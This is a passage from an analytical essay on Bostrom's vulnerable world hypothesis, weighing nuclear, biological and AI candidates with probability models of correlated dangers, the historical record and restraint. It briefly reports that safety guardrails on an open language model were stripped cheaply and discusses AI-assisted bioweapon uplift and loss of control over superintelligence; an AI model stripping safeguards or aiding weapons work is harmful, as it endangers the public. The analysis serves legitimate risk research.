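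Allison and Herzog assume that states attempt one covert programme every twenty years on average. They reason that about ten technically advanced states could try, each with a 0.5% chance of doing so in a given year. In a second version, the rate rises to as much as four times that once concealment is far ahead of detection. They also consider a case in which governments invest heavily in detection, adding 32 points in three steps by the sixth year. The table gives the expected number of undetected attempts in a decade.

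| Progress in AI | Initial doubling time for concealment | Fixed rate of attempts | More attempts when concealment leads | More attempts, but heavy investment in detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 36 months | 0.17 | 0.17 | close to 0 |
| Disruptive | 25 months | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Transformative | 7 months | 0.40 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

An expected 1.44 undetected attempts corresponds to a 76% chance of at least one. Allison and Herzog present the model as a way to structure thinking and not as a forecast. They are right to, because the 1.44 depends on assuming that more states would try, which is a guess about politics. At a fixed rate of one attempt every twenty years, we should expect half an attempt per decade. The model sets the minimum chance of detection at 10%, so the fixed-rate column can't exceed 0.45, however good AI becomes. One of their sensitivity checks also looks wrong.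 They write that raising the minimum chance of detection to 15% would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios, but by their own formula the risk would fall by only about 6%.

For Bostrom's hypothesis, the larger limitation is that the model covers only states. A few more nuclear states would make a Type 2a war more likely but wouldn't put a bomb in the hands of small groups. Allison and Herzog also cap the concealment score because better design tools can't remove the limits on material. They suggest that AI could help produce fissile material, which would matter much more than help with design, because plausible designs already exist. If someone found an easy way to make the material, the world would be much closer to easy nukes. For now, nuclear weapons are strong evidence that a technology can be severely destructive, and some evidence that such a technology is hard to make.

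### Biology

Pathogens avoid the material bottleneck because they make copies of themselves, and they can kill a large enough share of a population. The Black Death killed roughly a third of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, about twice Bostrom's 15% threshold, though on only one continent. Its victims had no antibiotics and didn't know what caused the disease, so we can't infer that a pathogen could do the same today.

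Nielsen offers a stronger argument than the easy nukes story that such a technology could exist. Therapies that use viruses require control over properties such as how a virus spreads and how the immune system responds to it. Nielsen's heuristic is that someone who learns to control a property to help patients can very often use the same control to harm people. This makes dangerous designs more plausible, but it doesn't show that anyone can push the properties far enough to devastate civilization, since a change that makes a virus more dangerous in one respect may weaken it in another. Nielsen also notes that experts disagree sharply about whether AI will let people create a virus by describing the properties they want.

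Nielsen removed a section on specific pathogens when he published the talk because he saw no good reason to collect such details in public. This was sensible, but when careful people withhold the most specific evidence for a high value of e, outsiders have to take some of it on trust.

There is better public evidence about how easy such weapons are to make. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had the motive, and by Nielsen's account it was surprisingly well organized, well funded and technically capable. Bostrom thinks it would probably have used nuclear or biological weapons if it had obtained them. Its biological attacks apparently killed nobody, but its 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands. Aum shows that the apocalyptic residual is real, and that money and scientific training were not enough for it to kill on a mass scale. But it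 was one group working with the tools of the 1990s, so it is weak evidence of what a similar group could do now.

One common explanation for such failures is a lack of tacit skill, which is ability gained through practice that is hard to write down, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. If laboratory work depends on tacit skill, a novice won't become dangerous just by reading a recipe or asking an AI to explain one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of whether AI helps novices with this kind of work.

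The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use both the internet and the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from a known genetic sequence, though the virus they made was harmless. The assessors didn't know who had used AI.

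Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main measure. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. The difference was clearest in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. AI users also tended to get further before they failed. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the models and users studied, a modest benefit is therefore likely and a very large one unlikely.

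So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. The tasks were also easier than a real project, because participants had the laboratory and materials ready and never had to join the steps into one continuous process. The trial may also have understated how useful AI can be, because participants had only four hours of training in using it, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis, and the models are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

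These results give the tacit skill argument mixed support. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits the idea that people learn laboratory work better by watching than by reading. But more than half of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult because it relies on tacit skill. In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave wrong information. This was a lack of knowledge rather than manual skill, so better models will probably reduce it.

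Before the results were known, subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) forecast that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. They overestimated both groups, the AI group by a factor of five. This is a reason to be cautious about expert forecasts of biological risk, although these forecasts were too alarming. But a success rate of about 6% would be little protection if many people tried and a single success were enough. Much would then depend on the obstacles the trial left out, such as obtaining materials and completing the whole process.

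The main public evidence on newer models comes from AI companies' assessments of their own products. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could do the work of the rare experts needed to develop a novel weapon.

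Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, was above the lower threshold and below the higher one. It said the second judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty". Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same verdict, because the new model shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the higher threshold. In November Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 was also below the higher threshold. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed, but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden change in advance.

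Others have criticized how Anthropic reaches these verdicts. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* pointed out that the company depends on evaluations that need a lot of human work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objected that the higher threshold now depends only on whether a model can replace scarce experts, when there may be other routes to a novel weapon.

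Neither threshold matches a Type 1 technology. The lower one concerns people with modest training but only known weapons, and no biological weapon so far has come close to killing 15% of humanity. The higher one concerns well-resourced teams with novel weapons, which might be much worse. The higher threshold is still closer to what Bostrom fears, because he counts a pathogen that is fairly hard to make if a single release could kill billions.

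Trained scientists may currently need more watching than novices, because they already have much of the tacit skill that novices lack. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (September 2026) reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of its models could support weapons development. Biology is the best current candidate for a Type 1 technology, since the severity is plausible and there is reason to expect that dangerous designs exist. The weakest part of the case is how easy such designs would be to make, though improving AI could further reduce the difficulty.

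### Advanced AI

AI could also lead people to dangers that nobody has thought of yet. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen develops an argument from his 2025 essay. He is concerned with artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that can quickly learn to do nearly all intellectual work far better than people. If it speeds up science, it will speed up the discovery of threats too, while many defences will still develop only as fast as institutions can act. He points out that the dangers we know about are those that "a very slow-moving species" managed to find. He considers it "very likely" that superintelligence would find recipes for ruin.

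Faster discovery by itself raises the second factor, r, but not the first, because even a superintelligence can't find a recipe that doesn't exist. In the running example, making discovery certain would raise r from 0.8 to 1 and the total from 10% to 12.5%. The effect would be much larger over just the next few decades, when r might otherwise be very small. Faster discovery could also raise w by leaving less time to prepare a defence.

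Nielsen's case includes the claim that AI will accelerate science, which he doesn't argue for in the talk but which has become easier to accept. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that the models had solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and designed three working electronic devices from scratch. But a new pathogen or explosive would also require physical experiments, which take time however good the theorist is.

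The claim that there is a terrible technology to discover rests mostly on intuition, as Nielsen admits. He says that people with certain kinds of expertise find the vulnerable world hypothesis very plausible, while people without it do not. The first group may know something that the second doesn't, or each may be generalizing from its own field. An outsider who can't tell which should probably use a wide range for e rather than either group's estimate.

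Nielsen treats vulnerability as a matter of degree and thinks it has grown. In 1900, he says, the great powers could cause enormous mayhem but not extinction. By 1960 they could plausibly threaten humanity's existence, though this would take a sizeable share of the world's resources. By 2026, bioengineering had made world-changing destruction plausibly available to smaller actors using far fewer resources. Hanson wanted to see data for this trend, but Nielsen gives only three dated judgements, and the last depends on biological work that novices in the trial mostly failed to complete.

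One objection is that a superintelligence could foresee dangerous technologies as well as invent them, so its developers could train it to leave them alone. Nielsen replies that such guardrails are unstable. Armed forces and some companies will want systems without them, and a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt found that removing them from an openly released language model cost only a few hundred dollars. Nielsen compares building guardrails to making matches that can't start a harmful fire. Societies deal with fire mainly through building materials, codes and detection, on which the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year by 2014. Both the objection and the reply concern whether people would reach a recipe and be ready for it, so neither changes the probability that one exists.

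Superintelligence might instead be the dangerous technology. Nielsen calls it a kind of recipe for ruin, because people could lose control of it. Counting it raises the probability that some devastating technology exists, but it fits Type 1 badly, since building the most advanced models takes a large company rather than a small group. The disaster would be closer to Type 2a if a few companies or states pressed ahead despite a known risk because they feared their rivals, and it would be Type 0 if they had misjudged a hidden risk. Superintelligence could become a Type 1 danger later, because a trained model is a file that people can copy easily, unlike plutonium. A defender who includes AI in e also has to reconsider w, because an AI that escaped control could do harm without the apocalyptic residual.

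The strict version of the hypothesis would be hard to defend even with a very good candidate, because if "extremely likely" means at least 95%, every factor must be at least 95%. Nielsen was thinking of recipes that would end humanity, and he would presumably give a higher probability to one that met Bostrom's lower threshold. But an e of 90% already rules out the strict version, however likely people are to misuse the technology or to defend themselves against it.

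## Without independence: several candidate dangers and the record so far

Someone who doubts every named candidate can still give e a high value, because people will probably invent a great many more things. Even if each invention is very unlikely to be a black ball, it can seem almost certain that at least one will be. Here a black ball means a technology that is cheap, easy to use and very destructive if nobody defends against it, so w still covers questions about misuse and defence.

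Suppose there are N future technologies, each with a chance p of being a black ball. If the dangers are independent, the chance that all N technologies are harmless is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one black ball is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For 1,000 technologies with a 0.1% chance each, this is about 63%. For 3,000 it is 95%, which would be enough even for the strict version of the hypothesis if the other three factors were certain.

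Multiplying the chances like this is correct only if learning that one technology is harmless gives us no information about the others. *Universal Doomsday* (2013), a paper about how long civilizations survive, models civilizations that face N independent threats, where the share that survives each threat is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. On average half survive each one, so the chance of surviving all of them is 2^−N, or one in 1,024 for ten threats. If the threats instead shared a single unknown survival rate, also equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the chance would be 1/(N + 1), or one in eleven for ten threats.

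### Correlated dangers

The dangers of future technologies are probably correlated. We don't know how hard nature makes mass destruction in general, and the answer affects many technologies at once. If small changes could easily make a virus far deadlier, dozens of biological techniques might be black balls, and otherwise perhaps none would be. (A vaccine that makes a virus less dangerous breaks independence in a different way, which matters more for w than for e.)

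Suppose there is a 90% chance that there are no black balls, and a 10% chance that one technology in a hundred is a black ball. Any particular technology still has a 0.1% chance of being a black ball. But the chance of at least one among the next 1,000 is now only about 10%, because there is a 90% chance that none exist.

We can replace these two possibilities with a whole range by using a beta distribution, a standard way to spread probability over an unknown rate between 0 and 1. With parameters 0.1 and 99.9, its average is 0.1%, so each technology again has a 0.1% chance of being a black ball. It puts half the probability on rates below about 6 in a million, and 17% on rates above 0.1%. If the rate is q, the chance of at least one black ball among 1,000 technologies is 1 − (1 − q)^1000. Averaging this over the distribution gives about 21%.

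In the example, a correlation coefficient of only about 0.01 between any two technologies is enough to make this difference. If one turned out to be a black ball, the chance that the next is also one would rise from 0.1% to about 1.1%. With perfect correlation, either all 1,000 technologies are black balls or none is, so the chance of at least one is 0.1%.

The table shows what we should expect in 1,000 possible futures, each with 1,000 new technologies.

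| How the dangers are related | Futures with at least one black ball | Average number of black balls in those futures |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 632 | 1.6 |
| Correlated (the beta distribution above) | 214 | 4.7 |
| Perfectly correlated | 1 | 1,000 |

In every row there are 1,000 black balls in total, or one per future on average. Correlation doesn't change the total, but it makes the black balls cluster, so that a few futures have many and most have none. A second black ball in the same future doesn't add to the number of futures with at least one.

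Engineers meet the same effect in systems that fail if any part fails. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) gives an example for AI systems that work in several steps. When the errors of two steps are correlated, the chance that at least one step fails is 8.3%, which is 15% lower than if the errors were independent, even though the chance that both fail is 6.7 times as high.

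The same paper warns that a positive correlation between every pair of failures does not guarantee this benefit. In one of its cases, the chance of at least one failure is 96%, compared with 87.5% under independence. Three dangers can produce these numbers if all three are real in 27% of futures, exactly one is real in 69%, and none is real in 4%. Each danger then has a 50% chance of being real, and each pair occurs together slightly more often than it would under independence. A critic therefore needs a reason to think that black balls cluster in a small share of futures, such as a common cause in biology, because showing that inventions are related is not enough.

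Correlation has the opposite effect on defences. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) considers ten safety techniques that each have a 10% chance of failing. If the failures were independent, all ten would fail once in ten billion cases. If they were perfectly correlated, the chance would be 10%, and nine of the techniques would add nothing. The uncertainty about nature that lets a critic lower e could therefore also raise w, if whatever made one pathogen hard to stop also defeated several kinds of protection.

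Putting the lower value of e into the four-factor calculation and changing nothing else would also understate the risk. In the running example, r × w × d is 0.2, so the total would be about 13% with an e of 63% and about 4% with an e of 21%. But when dangers are correlated, futures that contain black balls tend to contain several, which gives people more chances to reach one and misuse it. Suppose each black ball that exists has a separate 20% chance of leading to devastation. The total is then about 18% if the dangers are independent and about 10% if they follow the beta distribution. Correlation therefore cuts e by two thirds but reduces the total risk by less than half.

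### What holds under any correlation

Regardless of how the dangers are related, the chance of at least one black ball is no lower than the chance for the technology most likely to be one, and no higher than the sum of the chances for all the technologies (or 100%, if the sum is larger).

For 1,000 technologies, each with a 0.1% chance of being a black ball, these limits are 0.1% and 100%. Perfect correlation gives the lower limit. The upper limit would apply if every possible future contained exactly one black ball. Each technology would still have a 0.1% chance of being it, but a black ball would be certain. Dropping independence could therefore raise the estimate, but it is more likely to lower it, because there are clear reasons black balls might cluster and no obvious reason for every future to contain exactly one.

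The lower limit is the defenders' strongest point. Suppose there is a 5% chance that some engineered pathogen is a black ball, and a 1% chance for each of twenty other technologies. Then e is between 5% and 25%, and would be about 22% if the technologies were independent. Correlation can't bring e below 5%, so a critic who wants a lower figure has to show that the pathogen is less dangerous, or harder to make, than people think. In this respect, the reply that one technology is enough is correct, and it doesn't depend on the urn model.

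However, with the other factors unchanged, a floor of 5% gives a total risk of only 1%, far too low for the strict version. The floor is also only as reliable as the estimate for the leading candidate. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's warning that the figures he gave for various threats in his book *The Precipice* are meant to show only the right order of magnitude. (Ord was estimating the chance of existential catastrophe within a century, so his figures cover all four factors, not just e.) If the pathogen's 5% could just as well be 0.5%, the floor would drop to 1%, the chance for each of the other technologies. That fivefold difference is as large as the one between 5% and 25%. For someone trying to estimate e, studying the leading candidate could therefore be as useful as working out how all the candidates are correlated.

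The critics are right about the argument from counting. The step from "many inventions are coming" to "one of them is probably fatal" requires something close to independence. If the chances are independent, increasing the number of inventions from 1,000 to 10,000 raises e from 63% to over 99.99%. Under the beta distribution, the same increase raises e only from 21% to 37%, and even 100,000 inventions raise it to only about 50%. Reaching 95% takes about 3,000 inventions with independence and about a million billion under the beta distribution.

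Bostrom's remark that people will eventually draw a black ball if they keep drawing doesn't help here, because he assumes that the urn contains one. A defender could get the running example's value of 0.5 for e from about 700 independent inventions, or from a single candidate with a 50% chance. The single candidate would be much harder for a critic to dismiss, but nobody has yet published evidence that strong about any one technology.

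### What the record so far can show

People have already invented many things without devastating civilization. Whether this record should reassure us also depends on independence.

If we knew that each invention had an independent 0.1% chance of being a black ball, we would learn nothing from a thousand harmless ones. The chance of at least one black ball in the next thousand would still be 63%, just as a fair coin that has landed heads ten times still has a 50% chance of landing heads again. Under the beta distribution, a thousand harmless inventions would make low rates more likely, and the chance for the next thousand would fall from 21% to about 6%. With perfect correlation, one harmless invention would prove that all the others were harmless. The record therefore supports a critic only if independence fails, and defenders who assume independence with a known rate have to ignore it.

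The best-known way to learn from such a record is Laplace's rule of succession, which assumes that the share of black balls is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After n draws without a black ball, the chance of at least one in the next m draws is then m/(n + m + 1).

The formula comes from averaging over every possible share q. The chance of n harmless draws is (1 − q)^n, and its average is 1/(n + 1). For n + m harmless draws, the average is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second average by the first gives the chance that the next m draws are harmless, given that the first n were. Subtracting that chance from 1 gives the formula.

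Robert Harling (2020) applied the rule to Bostrom's urn in *A toy model for technological existential risk*. Harling treated a black ball as a technology that causes human extinction, and tried four ways of counting draws.

| What counts as one draw | Past draws (n) | Draws in the next century (m) | Chance of a black ball in the next century |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year, over the last 10,000 years | 10,000 | 100 | about 1% |
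| A year, over the last 250 years | 250 | 100 | about 28% |
| A year of one person's life, since 1750 | 620 billion | 1 trillion | about 62% |
| $1 billion of world GDP, since 1750 | 3.94 million | 37.6 million | about 90% |

Harling suspected that the size of a draw made little difference, but had not worked out why. If we count months instead of years in the second row, both n and m in the formula become twelve times larger, and the answer hardly changes. It depends on how big the next century will be compared with the past, by whatever measure we choose. The last row is so high because Harling assumed that the world economy would grow by 2% a year, which would make the next century's output more than nine times everything produced since 1750. Choosing between 1% and 90% therefore means deciding whether time, people or money best measures how much inventing goes on. GDP seems better than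 calendar years, since people invent far more in a year now than they did in the Stone Age, but doubling research spending may not double the number of new discoveries.

All four figures also depend on the assumption that the draws are exchangeable, meaning that the order of the colours doesn't affect their probability. Exchangeability is weaker than independence, because one draw can still be evidence about another. But it requires every past draw to be equally good evidence about every future one, so a harmless plough would be as much evidence that gene editing is safe as a harmless antibiotic is.

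This is hard to believe, and Harling doubted it too. As technology becomes more powerful, black balls may become more common, as if they lay further down in the urn. If so, we can learn little about what is below from the harmless inventions at the top. If we decide that only the last 50 years are comparable with what is coming, n is 50 and the answer in the second row rises from 28% to 66%. If none of the past is comparable, n is 0 and the answer is 99%.

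With all the evidence discarded, that last figure comes entirely from the starting assumption, which gives even the first invention in history a 50% chance of being a black ball. Nuño Sempere commented on Harling's post that, in his experience, Laplace's rule tends to give probabilities that are too high. He would prefer to allow some chance that there are no black balls at all, whereas the rule treats any event as certain to happen eventually.

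Suppose we start with a 50% chance that there are no black balls, and use Laplace's assumption for the other 50%. After 250 harmless years, the chance that there are any black balls falls to about 0.4%, and the chance of drawing one in the next century is about 0.1%, compared with 28% under Laplace's assumption alone. The result now also depends heavily on how much time counts as one draw. If we count months instead of years, it is about 0.01%, although nothing about the world has changed. Neither 28% nor 0.1% deserves much trust, because the difference between them comes almost entirely from what we assumed before looking at the record.

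Tabarrok's *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* suggests about 1 in 500 million as a reasonable upper bound on the ratio of black balls to white ones. The record alone could hardly support this bound, because ruling out a higher ratio with 95% confidence would take about 1.5 billion harmless draws, all exchangeable with future draws.

It is also not obvious that the record is free of black balls. Bostrom writes that no human civilization seems to have been destroyed by its own inventions. But he suggests that the European inventions behind ocean travel and conquest could count as a black-ball event for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia. In a footnote he adds that some local populations, such as the people of Easter Island, may have helped bring about their own collapse by cutting down their forests. None of these cases is a black ball for humanity as a whole, but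 someone could reasonably see them as warnings. Counting one black ball among the 250 past draws would raise the chance of another in the next century, under Laplace's rule, from 28% to 49%.

### Survivorship bias

Sempere also pointed out that nobody could look back on a record that ended in extinction. He imagined a 10% chance of extinction every year. Anyone still alive after 250 years would see no extinction in the record, and by Laplace's rule they would put the risk for the following year at only about 0.4%. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in 2010 that, for this kind of reason, we should have no confidence in history-based estimates of the risk of an event that would certainly wipe us out.

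The philosopher Teruji Thomas disagrees in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), arguing that survival is evidence of low risk even though nobody could have observed the alternative. At a risk of 10% a year, the chance of lasting 250 years is about 4 in a trillion, while at 0.1% a year it is 78%. People who have lasted that long therefore have a very good reason to favour the lower figure.

Thomas compares this with two ways of studying a diet. A researcher who seeks out ten 100-year-olds learns almost nothing from the fact that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. But if he had picked the same ten people at random when they were young, their all reaching 100 would be impressive. Critics of the historical record treat humanity like the first group, which Thomas argues overlooks what we learn from having survived at all. This seems right, because it would be strange to ignore a fact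 that one theory makes about 200 billion times less likely than another.

Survivorship bias is a less serious worry for Bostrom's main hypothesis than for his variant about existential catastrophe. A disaster that killed 15% of the world's people would leave the other 85% to record it, so the bias can do little to explain why history contains no such disaster. Harling made a similar point in reply to Sempere.

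### Have we just been lucky?

Bostrom says people have avoided black balls so far because "we have just been lucky", not because they were careful or wise. Ćirković objects that luck is notoriously hard to prove in science.

It is also possible that no black ball has ever been within reach. Someone who crosses a field without checking for mines is careless, but if there are no mines, he isn't lucky to survive. To show that humanity was lucky in this sense, Bostrom would need to show that disaster was likely, and the record is evidence against that. If each of a thousand past inventions had a 0.1% chance of being a black ball, the chance of avoiding them all was 37%, which would not have taken much luck. If each had a 1% chance, it was about 0.004%. Humanity would then have been extremely lucky, but a clean record would be so unlikely at 1% that the figure is very hard to believe.

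"Lucky" could also mean that people took risks they had no way of assessing, which is much easier to defend. Bostrom says we may count it as lucky that American scientists miscalculated the yield of the Castle Bravo bomb rather than, earlier, whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. The 1946 report that found ignition unreasonable to expect also said its argument was complex, lacked a satisfactory experimental foundation, and needed further work. The scientists were right that the atmosphere wouldn't ignite, and a mistake in their calculation would not have changed that. But they were relying on a kind of calculation that sometimes fails, in a case where failure could have killed everyone. This is a good criticism of how people make such decisions, but it gives no estimate of how many black balls are left.

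The best evidence for luck in the ordinary sense comes from the Cold War, when the danger was certainly real. Bostrom cites a 2013 estimate, based on near misses, that the United States and the Soviet Union had a less than 50% chance of avoiding nuclear war. President Kennedy put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at between one in three and one in two. The political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, however, think the probability was low throughout the Cold War.

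The number of near misses doesn't show how high the risk of war was, because each peaceful ending is also some evidence that war wasn't so close. If there had been twenty crises, each with a 50% chance of war, the chance of getting through them all would have been about one in a million. At 5% each, it would have been 36%. Kennedy could still have been right about the Cuban crisis if it was much more dangerous than the others.

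Even if humanity was very lucky during the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, the luck was in what two governments did with weapons they already had. That is a reason to worry about Type 2a vulnerabilities, in which powerful states have an incentive to strike first, but it doesn't make it more likely that someone will discover a bomb that anyone can build.

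## Without blindness: foresight, restraint and deliberate search

A dangerous technology does no harm if nobody ever makes it. In the running example, r, the chance that people reach a dangerous technology that exists, is 0.8. Someone drawing blindly from an urn can avoid a particular ball only by not drawing at all, but inventors can sometimes see what they are about to make, so they might keep inventing and choose not to make a few things.

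### Mapping possible technologies

Ćirković wants people to look into the urn, find the black balls and "leave them safely in the urn". They would map possible technologies in the style of the "tech trees" in strategy games, which show what a player has to invent before the next inventions become available. Researchers would then assess the risk of each branch, including those nobody has reached yet. He argues that surveillance and global governance, the measures Bostrom concentrates on, respond to a threat only after it has appeared, and that it makes more sense to steer the research that would produce it.

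One objection is that there are far too many possible technologies to map. Ćirković replies that even a rough map could be useful. His car has tens of thousands of parts that he doesn't understand, but a good mechanic can fix it when it breaks down by knowing roughly which groups of parts do what and which tend to fail. The comparison is less reassuring than he intends, because mechanics know which parts fail from the many cars that have already broken down, and nobody has a collection of black balls to learn from.

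Exploratory engineering gives him a better answer. It works out what known physics would allow people to build, so it could catch some dangers long before anyone can build the technology. It would miss dangers that depend on unknown physics, and experts can be wrong even about their own field. Ćirković notes in a footnote that Szilard's 1933 idea owed something to *The World Set Free*, a 1914 novel in which H. G. Wells predicted nuclear war. But anyone commissioning a map of nuclear technology in early 1933 would probably have gone not to Wells but to Rutherford, who thought atomic power was moonshine.

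Ćirković also lists experts who wrongly declared things impossible, such as Orville Wright, who said that no flying machine would ever fly from New York to Paris. He concludes that the burden of proof is on anyone who says the map can't be made. That seems backwards if people will rely on the map for their safety. A map showing half of the black balls would be useful, but its users would need to know that the other half were missing.

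### What has to continue

Bostrom's hypothesis begins "If technological development continues". Ćirković calls this phrase ambiguous and says the conclusion therefore doesn't strictly follow. The phrase could mean that people keep inventing things in general, or that they keep developing technology in every direction, including the dangerous one. Development in every direction would reach a black ball almost by definition, but a civilization could improve its medicines and computers for thousands of years without ever working on one particular kind of bomb.

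Bostrom seems to have the more general meaning in mind, because he advises against research into bioweapons, laser methods of enriching uranium, and kinds of geoengineering that would let one person drastically alter the climate. He also lists restricting technology first among four possible ways to stabilize the world, although he doesn't expect much from it.

The simple urn model leaves all this out. It makes disaster look inevitable as long as anyone keeps inventing, which Bostrom does not claim. Someone who takes the model literally could easily conclude that only broad limits on science would help, when narrow ones might be enough.

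In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) make a related criticism, accusing Bostrom and other scholars of existential risk of technological determinism, the belief that technology advances more or less by itself, whatever people decide. One piece of evidence is Bostrom's "Technological Completion Conjecture", which holds that unless technological development stops, people will obtain all important basic capabilities in the long run. Cremer and Kemp also describe a more sophisticated view, that military and economic competition will almost certainly lead someone to build any technology that offers a strong strategic advantage. If either view is right, r is close to 1 and foresight hardly matters.

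The charge is only partly fair to Bostrom. Cremer and Kemp cite his paper as an example of treating it as "outright impossible" to stop dangerous developments, but he only calls it unrealistic to stop technology altogether. Their claim that scholars in the field seldom examine the assumption is better supported. They note that people who readily propose halting risky biological research are unwilling to propose the same for AI, and suspect that this is more because those people want AI built than because it couldn't be stopped.

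Cremer and Kemp's main historical counterexample is weather modification. During the Vietnam War, the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon to disrupt enemy supply lines. A 1976 convention prohibited the hostile use of such techniques, and Cremer and Kemp write that it seems to have curtailed further research. This is a real case of restraint, but probably an easy one, because a state gives up less by renouncing an unreliable weapon than by renouncing a decisive one.

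The argument from competition is also weaker for weapons that would harm their users, which helps the critics. A pathogen that would kill the attacker's own population offers little strategic advantage, so states have less reason to race for it than they had for the atomic bomb. Many of the worst Type 1 technologies would be like this. They would appeal mainly to the apocalyptic residual, who don't care about advantage, and they might also come from research with another purpose.

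Bostrom himself proposes steering technology through differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones. He points out that this could be worth doing even if determinism were true and people were bound to develop everything eventually, because the dates and the order would still matter. When a scientist argues that somebody else will make the discovery anyway, Bostrom replies that the scientist's work either brings the discovery and its danger forward or wastes time and money.

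Cremer and Kemp ask why adjusting the speeds of many connected technologies across the whole world should be easier than simply banning the dangerous ones. Bostrom's concrete advice is close to a list of bans, so the two sides may disagree less than they seem to. Cremer and Kemp also doubt that anyone can tell, years or decades ahead, which technologies will turn out to be risky. The doubt is reasonable, but it applies equally to their own proposal, since a government has to know what to ban.

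### Everyone has to refrain

Recognizing that a technology is dangerous prevents it from being built only if everyone able to build it refrains. Suppose that twenty governments, companies or laboratories could build a technology they all know to be dangerous, and that each has a 99% chance of refraining in any given decade. Over a century there are 200 chances for one of them to build it, and the probability that none does is 0.99^200, or about 13%. If each has a 99.9% chance of refraining per decade, the probability is about 82%.

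Suppose that people recognize half of all such dangers in time, and are certain to reach the other half within the century. With the less reliable actors, r is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.87, or about 0.93. With the more reliable ones, it is about 0.59. If the other three factors in the running example stay the same, the chance of devastation is 11.7% with the less reliable actors and 7.4% with the more reliable ones, compared with the original 10%. The original r of 0.8 corresponds to actors who each refrain with a probability of about 99.5% per decade.

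The table gives r for some other combinations.

| Chance that each actor refrains, per decade | r if people recognize no dangers in time | r if they recognize half | r if they recognize 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| 99.99% | 1 | 0.51 | 0.12 |

Ćirković's map would therefore help much more if people were good at holding back. Raising the share of recognized dangers from half to 90% would lower r by only about 0.05 with restraint at 99%, but by about 0.33 with restraint at 99.9%. Even with perfect restraint, r can't fall below the share of dangers that nobody recognizes.

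It is hard to tell from history which row we are in. Suppose that twenty states could have developed weather weapons in the fifty years since the convention, and that none did. If each state had a 99% chance of refraining in each decade, the chance that none would develop them was 37%. If each had a 99.9% chance, it was 90%. The record therefore favours the higher figure by only about two and a half to one.

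These calculations treat the actors' choices as independent, which is no more realistic than treating the urn's balls as independent. Treaties, professional norms and taboos influence many people at once, so their choices are correlated. This correlation helps where safety depends on everyone refraining. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a strong norm takes hold for the whole century and each actor refrains with a probability of 99.99% per decade, and a 10% chance that no norm takes hold and each refrains with a probability of only about 90%. On average, each actor still refrains 99% of the time. But the chance that all twenty hold out for the century rises from 13% to 88%, because nearly all the lapses now happen in the few futures without a norm, where a single lapse would have been enough to cause failure anyway.

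But the norm has to last. If it had to be renewed every decade, with the same 90% chance of success each time, the chance of getting through the century would be about 39%.

Delay alone reduces r less. If differential development postponed every recognized danger by ten years, the twenty actors at 99% would have to get through nine decades instead of ten, and r would fall from 0.93 to 0.92. The stronger reason to delay is that a defence may arrive in the meantime, which affects w.

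### The unilateralist's curse

Giving each actor a 1% chance of building something known to be dangerous may be less pessimistic than it seems, because people can also break ranks when they honestly disagree about the danger. Bostrom discusses this in a footnote as the unilateralist's curse. It arises when several actors share the same goals, judge the evidence differently, and can each act without the others' consent. The most optimistic actor then makes the decision, and the more actors there are, the more optimistic that one is likely to be.

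Suppose twenty careful laboratories each study whether an experiment is safe. The experiment is far too dangerous to run, but each laboratory has an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead. The chance that at least one does so is 64%. If the laboratories agreed to abide by a majority vote, the experiment would go ahead only if at least eleven of them made the same mistake, and the chance of that is less than one in a billion. In reality, they would read the same papers and share some blind spots, so a vote would be less reliable than this, but it would still be far safer than letting each laboratory decide for itself.

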